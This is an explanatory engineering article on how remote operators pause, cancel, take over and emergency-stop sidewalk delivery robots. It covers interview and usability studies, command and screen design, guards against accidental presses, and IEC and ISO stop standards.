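# Operator controls for stopping, cancelling and taking over autonomous delivery and mobile robots

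## The robots, their remote operators and the ways a person can intervene

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small electric vehicle that carries food, groceries or parcels over the last stretch to a customer, mostly on pavements and at about walking pace. Onboard software does most of the steering. A remote operator is a person in an office, sometimes in another country, who can look through the robot's cameras, answer its requests for help, halt it or drive it. The operator can act on the robot only through a screen, a set of controls and a data connection.

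Delivery robot fleets have grown quickly. Serve Robotics (2026), a US company that delivers for Uber Eats and DoorDash, reported 2,000 deployed robots in 20 cities at the end of 2025, up from just over 100 two years earlier. Its competitor Starship, which began in Estonia, has several thousand around the world.

The hardware differs less between companies than the fleets do. Starship's robots have 12 cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Some of the cameras are time-of-flight, meaning they measure distance by timing reflected light. The robot weighs about 38 kg without cargo, according to Starship's *Who we are*, and travels at up to about 6.4 km/h. Serve's robots have a top speed of 7 mph (about 11 km/h). The robots send video to the operator and receive commands over the public mobile network, so the quality of the connection depends on local coverage. Starship says its robots handle all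 critical safety functions on board, even when the internet connection drops.

Other mobile robots raise many of the same design problems in different surroundings. Warehouse robots move shelves and pallets around a closed building, among trained staff. A stop that is harmless in a warehouse aisle can leave a delivery robot in the middle of a road. Hospital robots carry medicines and linen along corridors, past patients and visitors. Inspection robots make rounds in places that are hazardous to people, so the owner may want to avoid sending someone in to help.

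### One delivery, from the hub to the customer

An appendix to *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that scores robot navigation by its running cost, includes Serve's January 2024 account of a working day. The day starts at a hub near the delivery area, where employees clean and maintain the robots and run diagnostic tests. Most robots then drive out on their own. When an order arrives, the robot goes to the restaurant and stops outside, and staff get a message on the restaurant's tablet to come out and load it. The robot then drives to the destination, where the customer meets it at the kerb and unlocks the compartment with a phone app or a code on the touch screen.

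A person can intervene at almost any point in this sequence. Serve lists crossings and blocked paths among the reasons for remote help, and it sends an employee when a robot is damaged or has too little charge to get home. Companies and cities differ most in how they handle crossings. Starship maps its crossing points in advance, and its robots stay at the kerb if their software cannot confirm that the road is clear. In some places, the law requires a person to take each robot across. A person may also need to help at delivery if the lid jams or the customer's code doesn't work.

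Deliveries by robots labelled "autonomous" can still involve human work that is easy to miss. Fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) found that field operators quietly followed some delivery robots along the whole route, though the robots appeared to travel unassisted. A café owner in the same study pointed out that couriers come in to collect orders, but when a robot makes the delivery, the owner has to carry the order out and load it.

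### Watching, assisting, driving and walking over

The fullest account of what remote operators do is *Navigating the Last Mile* (*Sustainability*, June 2025), an interview study led from the University of Haifa. The researchers interviewed 15 people from the industry in five countries, chosen to cover different positions rather than to form a representative sample. The interviews, mostly online, lasted 45 to 60 minutes and used open questions about when a robot needs a person and what makes that person's job hard. Two researchers built a list of labels for recurring topics, applied it independently to transcripts in two rounds, discussed their disagreements, and then divided the remaining transcripts between them. New topics stopped turning up in the later transcripts, which the researchers took as a sign that 15 interviews were enough for an exploratory study.

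*Interviewing stakeholders on the teleoperation of last-mile delivery robots*, an early report on the same interviews by Grimberg, Boker and Lanir, lists the 15 interviewees by role. They include founders and executives of firms that sell remote-operation software, a head of marketing, a designer, an operations manager and a former head of fleet quality. None has remote operator as a job title. The results therefore largely describe operators' work as their managers and suppliers see it, and the Haifa researchers accept that people inside the control centres may have a different view. Confidentiality also kept the researchers from seeing the written procedures that operators follow and figures on how often they do each task.

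With that caution, the interviews give a clear picture of the forms the work takes.

Remote monitoring means watching self-driving robots without giving them commands. The operator sees video along with speed, location and battery level, usually for several robots at once. *Attune* (2026), a paper on a tool for studying where robot operators direct their attention, distinguishes continuous watching from management by exception, in which an operator looks at a robot only after an alert. Public statements can blur this distinction. An older Starship help page describes the company's robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant". But after a robot and a bus collided in Tallinn, the company's head of operations told the Estonian public broadcaster ERR that nobody watches each robot at every moment. With several thousand robots, he said, constant watching would be neither physically possible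 nor economically sustainable (*Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*). An office team takes over when needed.

In remote assistance, the operator gives the robot a high-level instruction and the robot carries it out, with software doing all the steering. In the simplest version, the robot halts at a difficult spot and the operator can only tell it to go. In other versions, the operator clicks on a destination on a map or draws the path the robot should follow. Most of the Haifa interviewees preferred this to driving the robot remotely, partly because of cost. One explained that companies will not add sensors or pay for a faster video link just so that someone can occasionally drive.

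In remote driving, an operator steers the robot directly and continuously from a distance. Operators use a game controller, the arrow keys on a keyboard, or sometimes a wheel and pedals, and they watch video from the front, back and sides at 20 to 30 frames a second. They cannot feel the ground, and they may hear little or nothing of the street. An operator who switches to another robot also does not know what happened to it a minute earlier. Interviewees said remote driving is tiring and needs far more concentration than one would expect from the controls.

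When a robot has tipped over, run out of charge or permanently lost its connection, a field crew has to go to it. Crews are expensive, and according to one interviewee, operators often call them before working through the steps in their script, such as resetting a camera or restarting the onboard computer. The interviews cannot show how common this is. Sometimes a passer-by helps a robot before a crew arrives. In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) describe seeing this during a 2021 pilot of small Kiwibot robots in Pittsburgh. A woman inspected a robot whose wheel had dropped into a gap, lifted it out, patted it and walked on.

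### The situations that call for a person

The largest and most varied group of situations in the Haifa study involves people getting in a robot's way. Children surround a robot to see whether it stops. Pranksters put a traffic cone in its path or a bucket over its cameras, and admirers crowd around it to take a photograph. The operator may have to ask people to move, talk to them through the robot's loudspeaker or seek help from someone nearby. Drivers are harder to deal with. One interviewee, a designer, described a robot that signals with its lights at a crossing and then takes a few seconds to start. By then the driver has decided that the robot is not coming, and both set off at once.

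Seven of the 15 interviewees named communication as a primary obstacle, though this count doesn't show how often communication fails. They said that mobile networks overload when many devices share them, that tall buildings weaken the signal, and that several operators opening several cameras at one junction can saturate their shared connection. A robot may therefore need help because its connection is poor, and the operator has to use that same connection to help it.

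Routes can also be blocked by bins, parked cars, prams and abandoned scooters. The robot's software first tries to plan a way round, and if it finds none, it sends an alert. According to Grimberg and colleagues, this happens so often partly because robots may follow only approved paths, so a detour that any pedestrian would take can be closed to them. Weather and bad surfaces cause similar trouble. Snow hides the edge of the path, ice makes the wheels slip, and a groove in the paving can trap a wheel.

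Malfunctions range from a flat battery or a failed camera to a robot that breaks down halfway across a street and stops traffic. The interviewees also described junctions too complicated for the robot to handle alone, and places where regulations require a person. In those places, the operator approves or drives a crossing that the software might well have managed. A designer who counts interventions should count these separately from failures of autonomy.

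Street observations support much of this list. Over 25 hours, the Pittsburgh team saw children block robots and cracks in the pavement trap them, and staff had to walk over and free them. But nearly all of the pilot's trips were simulated deliveries, and the robots did not go out in heavy rain or snow, so the pilot provides no evidence about bad weather. In Stockholm, where Sweden's first unaccompanied delivery fleet started work in 2025, Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*, report shop signs and building materials as hazards on narrow pavements, and Christmas tree sales in the robots' way. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains more generally that the robots too often do not understand the rules of the road or the sidewalk.

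### Stopping, ending a task and taking control

Several everyday words for intervention sound interchangeable and are not. The table gives the sense each has from this point on.

| Term | Meaning | Who or what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halt, but keep the task so that the robot can resume it | Operator |
| Cancel | Request that the robot end its task in an orderly way | Operator |
| Abort | Order to end the task at once, even with work unfinished; in some robot software, the robot itself gave up | Operator (or, in that software, the robot) |
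| On-screen stop | Stop command from a graphical interface, through ordinary software and networks | Operator |
| Emergency stop | Stop function built to safety standards | A person using a dedicated physical device |
| Protective stop | Stop without any human order | The robot's own safety sensors |
| Takeover | Transfer of control from software to a person | Operator or robot, depending on the design |
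| Handback | Return of control from the person to the software | Usually the operator |

A hypothetical robot shows how the ways of intervening differ. It travels at 6 km/h (1.67 metres per second), the speed given for a 2017 Starship robot in the Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot* entry and the top speed on a manufacturer's data sheet in *CostNav*. It carries a hot meal, streams video to an operator in an office, and has sensors that can stop it automatically.

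For example, builders might have stacked boards across most of the pavement ahead of a robot delivering a meal. The robot's sensors detect the stack and trigger a protective stop. Its software finds no permitted way round and alerts the operator, who opens the cameras. If a builder tells the operator that the boards will be gone in five minutes, the operator pauses the task. The robot keeps the meal on board and the destination in memory so that it can carry on later. If the boards will be there all day, the operator cancels the task. The robot then completes any remaining steps, such as backing away from the stack, reporting the order as undelivered and returning to the restaurant. An abort skips these steps and ends the task immediately, which may leave the robot blocking the gap that pedestrians need.

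Suppose instead that the gap looks just wide enough. The operator can draw a path through it, which is remote assistance. The software remains the control owner, meaning that it still drives the robot. Or the operator can take over and steer, becoming the control owner until a handback on the far side. Halfway through, a child runs up. The operator clicks the on-screen stop, and the command has to cross the mobile network before the wheels slow down. A builder standing beside the robot could press an emergency stop button, if the robot has one, without depending on that network. The two stops differ in how soon the robot halts, what can fail before it does, and whether the meal is still due to be delivered afterwards.

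Even if all of these controls are present and working, the operator might still have little effect on what happens. Grimberg and colleagues found that it takes a few seconds to look at the camera picture and understand the scene. In three seconds the example robot moves five metres. They also found that operators can mistake a lost video feed for an unchanged scene, and so see no reason to press the stop button. One of the Haifa interviewees, who runs a company that builds remotely operated robots, said of takeover that "just because I've gained control of the device doesn't mean I understand the situation". It is easy to check on a screen or in a specification that a control is present, but much harder to establish whether it lets a person change what the robot does in time to matter.

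## Choosing the commands and laying out the screen

It works better to choose the commands before designing the screen. The designer first lists the situations in which a robot needs a person and writes down what the operator has to achieve in each. The designer then derives commands from those goals, decides who may give each command, and places the commands on a screen last. Starting with the buttons often produces a copy of the robot's software, with one button per function.

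### From situations to commands

Among published work on delivery robots, the University of Haifa group's comes closest to following this procedure. In their early findings, Grimberg and colleagues sort requests for help roughly into three kinds: the robot needs permission to proceed at a place mapped in advance, such as a crossing; it is stuck; or its connection or positioning signal is poor. Customers also ask for help, so a list compiled only from the robots' alerts would be incomplete.

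A single situation can give the operator several tasks, each of which needs its own command or commands. If boards block the pavement, for example, the operator may need to find out how long they will stay, get the robot past them, keep the remaining gap free for pedestrians, and tell the customer that dinner will be late.

Lanir's *Teleoperation Interfaces for Last-Mile Delivery Robots* summarises workshops in which participants identified 35 distinct tasks and 76 commands across 12 scenarios. They then organised the commands by card sorting, in which people put cards that seem to belong together into piles. A pile that many people make is a candidate for a menu heading. Participants agreed moderately on which commands were essential and on how to group them.

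Seventy-six commands is about two per task, and far too many to show at once at a readable size. The moderate agreement also suggests that no single menu structure will be obvious to every operator. A company would benefit from repeating the sorting with its own staff and adding a search box for commands they still can't find. Lanir's one-page summary gives the totals but not the commands or the number of participants, so it supports the procedure better than it supports any particular menu.

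Only research on road vehicles provides a list that spells out the commands. Tener and Lanir (2024), in *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 people, most of them experienced in operating ground vehicles remotely. They showed the participants short simulated videos of nine difficulties, including a fallen tree and a dog in the road, described a flat tyre in words, and asked which high-level commands would resolve each one. They merged synonyms such as "continue" and "go ahead" and dropped commands that came up fewer than three times. The remaining commands fell into six groups, which were communication, route, pace, driving modes, camera views and position in the lane.

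Taking manual control came up 72 times, "continue" 51 times, "reroute" 45 times and "stop" six times. These counts should not be read as a ranking of importance, because the participants were considering how to get vehicles out of difficulty, and none of the ten scenarios was an imminent collision. A designer who collects commands this way needs to add scenarios in which the robot is moving normally but doing the wrong thing.

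Some of the road commands, such as those for passengers and lanes, have no use on a sidewalk, but talking to people nearby matters more. Boker (2026), in *Designing Last-Mile Delivery Robot Systems*, writes that operators often need to communicate with bystanders during an intervention and that current methods fall short in street noise, across a language barrier or when the message is at all subtle. A "speak" command should therefore probably include prepared messages in the local languages and a way to show text on the robot. Several of the road-vehicle operators thought a horn was aggressive, and a few proposed a bell, which suits a sidewalk robot better.

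Each command also needs a definite end. "Progress slowly" confused participants in Tener and Lanir's 2024 study because they could not tell whether the vehicle would creep until told otherwise or stop after a fixed distance. One participant proposed defining it as half a metre, and another wanted the vehicle to move for as long as the operator held the button down. If the release signal takes half a second to reach the robot over a mobile network, a robot creeping at 0.3 metres per second travels another 15 cm, and the example robot at its full 6 km/h travels another 83 cm. The fixed step is better for squeezing past an obstacle because the robot measures the half metre with its own wheels and stops regardless of the connection.

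### Who may give a command

A supervisor, a second operator or a field technician may also want to direct the robot, in addition to the operator at the screen. Several of the road-vehicle interviewees wanted a police officer to be able to direct the vehicle's route through an app. Each additional person who can give orders increases the chance of contradictory ones.

*Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets several operators share a team of robots, with a lock so that only one can control a given robot at a time. Any operator can request control of a robot, but while one holds the lock, the robot's software discards messages from the others, and only the holder can release the lock. The system came after the group, at Carnegie Mellon University, took part in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition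 run by the US military's research agency in which a single operator directed a team of robots exploring tunnels and caves.

Accepting commands only from the operator who holds the lock is sensible for route changes but would be dangerous for stops. If a colleague saw a robot rolling towards a child and pressed the stop button, the robot would discard the message because someone else held the lock. Every operator who can see the robot should be able to stop it, and the lock should govern every command that sets it moving again.

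The operator's power to overrule the robot also needs a limit. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, suggest that an operator should be able to overrule a logical constraint but not a physical one. A car stuck behind an animal may cross a continuous lane line with the operator's permission, but it should refuse an instruction to drive into a wall. On the pavement, the operator could let the robot leave its approved strip to get round some boards, but could not make it push through them. The rule is harder to apply when the sensors report an obstacle and the operator sees only a shadow. The operator may be right, but is judging from a camera picture, so should at least look carefully before overruling the sensors, and the robot should then move slowly.

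### A command screen in front of 14 experts

*Guiding, not Driving* contains the most detailed test of such commands on a screen. The prototype is a tablet interface for robotaxis and shuttle buses, meant to stand beside a steering wheel and large video screens. It has 175 linked screens covering three situations: police blocking the road, a turn into heavy traffic, and an obstacle in the lane.

A status bar along the top shows the road situation, the state of the vehicle and the control owner, which is the vehicle, a remote assistant giving commands, or a remote driver. Most of the screen shows the vehicle from behind and above, overlaid with round buttons for functions an operator may need in any situation. A menu on the right has two tabs. "Contextual Commands" lists commands that fit the problem the vehicle has detected, such as "Bypass from Left" for a fallen branch. "All Commands" lists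 every command in groups and has a search function.

Fourteen experts tried it in video calls of about 90 minutes. Twelve had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army, and two had helped develop such systems. They talked aloud while they explored the screens and resolved each situation in more than one way, then filled in questionnaires.

All but one participant thought that guiding a vehicle by commands was realistic and desirable. Several added that it depends on the situation, and one estimated that commands could handle seven in ten cases. Four preferred a wheel and pedals for the turn into heavy traffic. One of them explained that a motorcycle might appear, and she would then want to swerve rather than just stop.

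The participants' complaints are more useful to a designer than their approval. Several did not recognise the stop button, which showed a hand. They wanted it much bigger, in the panel with the other commands, and labelled with the word STOP. Two also asked for a physical emergency stop. Several found the display of who had control too easy to miss, and one thought a change of control meant that a passenger was now driving. Eleven of the 14 did not understand the translucent red wall that appeared in front of the vehicle to show that it was braking, and eleven thought the microphone icon meant "mute". Three said the video takes up so much attention that an operator may miss a warning at the edge of the screen.

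On a standard usability questionnaire, where 1 is best and 7 is worst, the prototype averaged 2.78, about the same as the 2.82 typical of 21 earlier studies. It scored worse than usual on information quality, at 3.46 against 3.02. These scores are only a rough guide because the study had 14 participants.

The test also used still pictures with predefined clickable areas, so participants could not judge the speed of other vehicles. Tener and Lanir note that without live feedback it was hard to understand who was in control. The prototype mostly lacked error handling. The results are good evidence that people misread certain labels and symbols, which still pictures are enough to test, but they cannot show whether an operator would stop a real vehicle in time, let alone a 38 kg robot among pedestrians.

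### Fixed menus and menus that change

When there are dozens of commands and the screen has room for perhaps ten, a designer can either keep the same buttons in the same places or change which buttons appear depending on the situation.

*Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes a largely fixed screen layout that the authors' team at the Technical University of Darmstadt used in rescue-robot competitions. Robot status is on the left, cameras are in the middle and commands are on the right. The full list of actions is alphabetical, and the operator drags the ones needed for a mission into custom folders. During a mission, a tab shows the list of tasks, with buttons to pause or resume, stop, skip the current task or go back to the previous one. The arrangement changes only when a person changes it, so the operator can learn where things are.

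The interface that Sriganesh and colleagues built after the Subterranean Challenge shows only the commands that are valid at that moment. "Start convoy" appears when the operator selects several robots. If the operator selects a robot that is already following in a convoy, "stop convoy" and "peel off" appear instead. Each robot runs a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that determines which mode it may enter. For example, if the robot has not worked out its position on a map, the tree rejects a request for a driving mode that depends on one. The robot reports its state to the operator's screen, and the menu changes to match.

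In the competition, the team had used a screen tailored to the contest's format, and people sat beside the operator to give reminders of tasks to complete. The team understandably wanted a screen that left less for people to remember. They write that showing only valid actions can significantly reduce the operator's mental workload. This is plausible, but they base it on their field experience and other teams' accounts, not on an experiment comparing the two menus.

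A changing menu, unlike a fixed one, can omit the command the operator needs, even when the operator can see what is wrong. The menu depends on the robot's assessment of its situation, and the operator has often been called because that assessment is wrong. For example, if the robot classifies the boards on the pavement, and the builders standing around them, as a crowd, the menu offers "wait" and "speak" but not the command that would solve the problem, which is to draw a path through the gap. Similarly, if the robot registers its position as still on the kerb when it is a metre into the road, the command to clear the crossing does not appear.

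Tener and Lanir assume that a vehicle can usually identify why it has stopped, and they provide the "All Commands" tab for when it can't. It is worth copying this tab and also distinguishing commands that are impossible, such as unlocking a lid that has no motor, from those the software merely rates as unhelpful. The interface can remove impossible commands or grey them out with the reason beside them. It should move commands that only seem unhelpful to a less prominent place and keep them available.

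If buttons move when the robot's state changes, an operator reaching for "wait" may press "go" instead. Commands that change with the robot's state should therefore appear in a reserved area, and the layout should not shift while the operator is reaching for a button.

The stop button should be in the same place on every screen and in every mode, even when the software shows the robot as stationary, because that status may be out of date. The robot should not check preconditions before acting on a stop request. One participant in Tener and Lanir's 2024 study said of the first design, "I'm missing a clear STOP button that stops the AV no matter what". A permanently visible button only partly solves this problem, since the command still has to reach the robot.

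### What the operator needs to see

Commands and information must share limited screen space. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) set out to establish which items should always be displayed. They cite an earlier list of 80 requirements, which Graf and Hussmann cut to 20. Wolf and Diermeyer collected 57 kinds of information from more than 60 existing interfaces. Nine experts then rated each kind as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2) at five stages, from self-driving through remote operation and back to self-driving. Four of the experts rated them for remote assistance and five for remote driving.

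The researchers built a click-through screen from the remote-assistance ratings. They then had 36 people, most of them non-experts, try it and rate its contents again. The table gives average ratings for the stage when the operator is guiding the vehicle.

| Information | Experts | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Camera video | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Control owner | 2.00 | 1.47 |
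| Control mode | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| Map | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| Signal delay | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Network quality | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| Microphone to the outside, on or off | 1.50 | 0.72 |

An average of 2.00 means that all four experts called the item necessary. The panel is small, but its disagreement with the online participants is informative. The two groups differed most in the table over the outside microphone, the control mode, the map and the network quality. The online participants clicked waypoints along 50 metres of a quiet American street, where they could not lose the connection and had nobody to talk to. As Wolf and Diermeyer recognise, they had no need for these displays. A designer who uses a smooth demonstration to decide what to remove from a screen is likely to remove what the operator needs when something fails.

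The same study compared a screen that always showed everything with one that showed fewer items while the vehicle drove itself. Participants took 65 seconds on average to finish with the reduced version and 77 with the full one, and they rated the reduced version more usable. But everyone used the full version first and repeated the same route with the reduced one, so practice alone could explain the improvement. A third of the participants noticed no difference between the two. The experiment is weak evidence for an adaptive screen, though four participants complained unprompted of too much information.

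For a sidewalk robot, the list should omit seats and seat belts and add the state of the lid. The experts gave battery level only 0.50 for remote assistance, but an operator needs to know it when deciding whether a small robot can wait ten minutes for some builders. It could appear only when the operator opens the pause command.

### Size, labels, colour and alarms

Bigger and nearer targets are quicker to hit. Fitts's law, published in 1954, gives the time for a pointing movement in its common modern form as *a* + *b* log₂(*D*/*W* + 1), where *D* is the distance to the target, *W* is its width, and *a* and *b* are constants measured for the person and device. If the mouse pointer is 600 pixels from the stop button, the logarithm is 4 for a button 40 pixels wide and about 2.6 for one 120 pixels wide. With *b* assumed to be 0.15 seconds, the larger button saves about a fifth of a second, in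 which the example robot travels 35 cm. That saving is useful but small compared with the few seconds an operator needs to make sense of the picture. A large button in a permanent position helps more because operators don't have to search for it.

Words are safer than icons for labelling any command that moves or stops the robot. Eleven of 14 experts misread a microphone icon, and six thought the map icon meant "full screen". The label should name the command's effect. "Cancel" alone is a particularly bad label because it closes a window in most software, so "Cancel delivery" is clearer.

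The mode display has to prevent mode error, in which a person acts correctly for a different mode from the one the machine is in. An operator who believes that the software is driving may take both hands off the controls of a robot that is waiting to be steered. To reduce this risk, the Darmstadt interface changes the colour of the entire screen with the mode: blue for autonomous, orange for remote driving, vermilion for operating the robot's arm and bluish green for a safe mode. The team chose colours that colour-blind people can tell apart. A tint across the whole screen is much harder to overlook than the small status label that Tener and Lanir's participants criticised, though neither test measured how many mode errors the tint prevents.

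There is no shared colour code. Blue means that the robot is driving itself in the Darmstadt interface, but in Wolf and Diermeyer's the screen turns from green to blue when the robot needs a person. Someone who moved from one to the other would misread the colour. There are also too few distinct colours to give each meaning its own, and Fabian and von Stryk use orange for remote driving, for warnings and for a cancelled action. The screen should therefore always show the mode in words too, such as "Software driving" or "You are driving", and red is best kept for stop and for faults that need action at once.

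An alarm has to draw the operator's attention away from the video. The Darmstadt team's notices slide in from the top of the screen when an action starts, because sudden movement attracts the eye, and then stay nearly still until the action ends. A sensor reading in the dangerous range turns red and grows slightly. The team cites published research into attention for the sliding notices, but for the sensor display it gives only its aim, which is to draw the eye without distracting the operator too much. Sriganesh and colleagues add a panel that orders messages by priority.

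Control rooms in other industries commonly reserve alarms for conditions that require someone to act, and log everything else silently. This convention also suits robot fleets. An alert such as "Robot 14 stopped on crossing, 20 seconds" should make a sound and appear on the video picture, but a robot finding its own way round a bin should only be logged. The message should name the robot, the problem and how long it has lasted, and should stay on screen until the problem ends, even if the operator silences the sound. These recommendations do not come from trials with delivery-robot operators, and a company adopting them should check how many alarms its operators receive in an hour.

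### Guarding against accidental presses

Designers commonly use three safeguards against accidental taps and clicks. A confirmation dialog requires the operator to confirm the command. A press-and-hold button responds only after continuous pressure for, say, a second. Undo lets the operator reverse a command after it has gone through.

Dialogs are the most familiar option, but they can cover the video just when the operator most needs to see it, and a person who confirms the same question forty times a shift will probably stop reading it. Fabian and von Stryk follow design guidelines that advise against pop-up boxes except in critical events, and some of Tener and Lanir's participants complained of too many confirmation buttons. A dialog works best when it adds information, such as "This order will be refunded", to a decision that can wait.

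Press-and-hold doesn't cover the picture on the screen and is difficult to do by accident, but it adds the same delay every time. Undo requires nothing more from an operator who meant the command. It works only if the effect can be reversed, so it suits a change of destination but not a movement that could injure someone. For some commands, the software can make undo possible by delaying the effect, for example by waiting five seconds before telling the customer that the order is cancelled.

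Neither Tener and Lanir nor Wolf and Diermeyer compared these guards, so the choice between them here is based on reasoning about their trade-offs. A guard is worth having when the accidental presses it prevents would do more harm than the delay it adds to every deliberate press.

A stop command is clearly better without a guard such as a confirmation dialog or a held button, because each second spent on one lets the example robot travel another 1.67 metres towards whatever the operator has seen. An accidental stop usually delays a delivery by only a few seconds. It can be more serious in the middle of a road, but even there, making restarting quick is a better remedy than slowing every genuine stop to prevent a rare mistaken one.

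With a restart, unlike a stop, an accidental command is a bigger risk than a delay. The robot is standing still, so one more second seldom matters, but an accidental restart might set it moving as a builder bends down to free its wheel. Restarting should therefore require a deliberate action. A press-and-hold button beside the live picture is a reasonable choice because the operator keeps looking at the street while pressing it.

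This is also the reason to reject one suggestion from the prototype test, a single button that switches between STOP and GO. On a slow connection, the operator presses the button to stop the robot, sees it still moving and presses again, and the second press restarts it. The Darmstadt interface has a milder form of this problem because the button that starts an action becomes its "Cancel" button while the action runs, so an impatient double click could start a task and end it. Stop and restart need separate buttons some distance apart, and pressing stop repeatedly should have the same effect as pressing it once.

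### A command table for a blocked pavement

The table applies all this to the earlier example, in which builders' boards have halted the robot. The "assigned operator" is the operator who holds the lock on this robot.

| Command | Effect | Who may give it | How it is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Robot halts and stays halted | Any operator who can see the robot | Resume |
| Speak | Opens the loudspeaker and microphone, or plays a prepared message | Assigned operator | Close the channel; words already spoken stay spoken |
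| Pause delivery | Robot waits and keeps the task | Assigned operator | Resume |
| Resume (press and hold) | Robot continues its task | Assigned operator, after looking at live video | Stop or pause |
| Forward half a metre | Robot creeps 0.5 m and halts | Assigned operator | Stop ends it early; reverse if the space behind is clear |
| Draw path | Robot follows a drawn path, with its obstacle sensors active | Assigned operator; a supervisor too if the path enters the road | Stop, then draw another |
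| Reroute | Robot takes another approved way; the new arrival time appears first | Assigned operator | Choose the old route again |
| Take over | Operator steers | Assigned operator | Hand back |
| Cancel delivery | Robot backs away, reports the order undelivered and returns | Assigned operator | Undo within five seconds; after that, a new task |
| Abort task | Task ends at once and the robot stays where it is | Assigned operator or supervisor | Cannot be reversed; needs a new task |
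| Send field crew | A technician sets out for the robot | Assigned operator | Call the crew back |

Eleven commands are still a lot for one menu. Stop stays in a fixed place, apart from the rest. Speak, pause and take over are useful in nearly every situation, so they can also have permanent places. The others can go in the part of the menu that changes with the situation. The full list should be one click away in case the robot misidentifies the situation, for example by mistaking boards for a crowd.

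The last column helps the designer choose the guards. Pausing is easy to reverse, so a single click is enough. Cancelling a delivery has a short undo period because the customer has not yet heard about it. Aborting cannot be undone, so it is the only command here that needs a dialog, which should include a line saying where the robot will be left standing. Requiring the supervisor's consent for a path into the road is company policy and may be unworkable at a busy hour. If the supervisor takes four minutes to answer, operators will soon learn to take over and drive the robot round the boards themselves, so the rule will lead to remote driving in traffic instead of a drawn path.

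## Stopping the robot, and what happens when the connection fails

A stop command has to take effect faster than any other command. It travels from the operator's office computer through a mobile network, the robot's software and a motor controller to the brakes, and a fault in any of these can delay or prevent the stop.

### From the finger to the wheels

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
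|---|---|---|
| Screen | The program turns the click into a stop message for one robot | The program has frozen, or the operator has selected the wrong robot |
| Network | The message crosses the internet and a mobile network | It arrives late or not at all |
| Robot software | The onboard computer reads the message and sets the speed to zero | The program has crashed, or another program keeps sending drive commands |
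| Motor controller | The electronics slow the motors | The controller holds the last speed it received |
| Brakes and tyres | Friction stops the robot and keeps it still | The brakes are worn, the pavement is icy, or the robot tips over |

*From Concept to Reality* (Thiel, Ziegenbein and colleagues, 2023) describes a sidewalk delivery robot that guards against some of these failures. The group, at Hamburg University of Technology, built the robot with a top speed of 6 km/h and obtained permits to run it in the German town of Lauenburg. If every program that sends drive commands fails, the robot detects that commands have stopped arriving and brakes smoothly. This protects against a software crash but not against a program that keeps sending the wrong speed. A stop command therefore has to latch, meaning that the robot ignores all later drive commands until someone deliberately releases the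 stop.

The operator also needs to know whether the robot has received the stop command and whether it has stopped moving. The screen should show "Stop sent", "Stop received" and "Standing still" as separate states, with the last based on wheel sensors. If the screen still shows only "Stop sent" after a second, the operator can at least phone someone nearby.

An emergency stop button on the robot avoids the first three steps. Pressing the button on top of the Hamburg robot cuts power to the motors and engages fail-safe brakes, which grip when they lose power. A person walking with the robot wears a second button that does the same by radio.

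### Stop categories

Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. According to Schneider Electric, in a category 1 stop the motors keep their power while they bring the machine to a controlled halt, and then lose it. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards.

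A category 0 stop depends least on software, but a robot that loses motor power on a hill will roll unless a brake catches it, and a brake that grips too hard may tip it over. The Hamburg robot has a high centre of gravity and a short wheelbase, and Thiel and colleagues found that emergency braking on slopes or at speed made it less stable. They delayed the mechanical brakes slightly so that deceleration over the whole stop matched 3.5 m/s², the minimum German road rules required.

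Category 1 gives a smoother stop, but it relies on the motor controller working until the robot is stationary. Stopping from 6 km/h at a deceleration of 2 m/s² takes 0.83 seconds. A separate timer could cut the power after one second, whether or not the controller has stopped the robot. The changes in the revised standard (IEC, 2016) included requirements for safe torque off, a function that stops a motor drive from producing any turning force while the rest of the electronics stay on.

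Category 2 suits an ordinary pause, such as waiting at a kerb with the motors powered. The engineering article *Stop Categories* notes that it does not qualify as an emergency stop, because the motors still have power and a fault could set the machine moving again.

A stop category describes how the machine halts, while an emergency stop is a safety function that a person starts with a single action. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* says the two are commonly confused. An on-screen stop with category 0 behaviour at the motors is not an emergency stop, because everything between the mouse and the motors is ordinary software.

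### What an emergency stop has to do

The main requirements for emergency stops are in ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization. The standard has been under periodic review since October 2025. An emergency stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, except other protective functions. Once someone triggers it, it must stay in force until a person resets it by hand at the device, and the reset must not itself start the machine.

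The stop must also not create new hazards, and the person pressing the button must not have to weigh up the consequences first, so the designer has to do this in advance. For example, cutting power to the motors should leave the lights, cameras and loudspeaker on, so that drivers can see the halted robot and the operator can see the street.

Under ISO 13850, one button normally stops the whole machine, but a single button for all linked machinery may be wrong if stopping everything would create additional hazards. For example, an office button that halted an entire fleet because of one faulty robot might leave twelve working ones standing on crossings.

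If a prankster presses the stop button on an unaccompanied robot in a public street, a field crew has to go out and reset it by hand because the office cannot release it. The Hamburg robot avoided this problem because a trained person always walked with it. A company without such an escort has to choose between letting bystanders stop a robot that is hurting someone and preventing pranksters from stranding it. Injury is the worse outcome, so the button should normally stay. Recessing it and requiring a firm press would at least reduce accidental stops.

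### When a stop from a distance qualifies

An on-screen stop does not meet the availability requirement because the program may be closed, the computer may be restarting, or the network may be down. Fabian and von Stryk include a stop switch in their rescue-robot interface but advise using it only in non-critical situations. They cannot guarantee that it will work because it depends on ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot software, and on ordinary network transmission. Their hardware emergency stops send their status to the same software but trigger independently of it.

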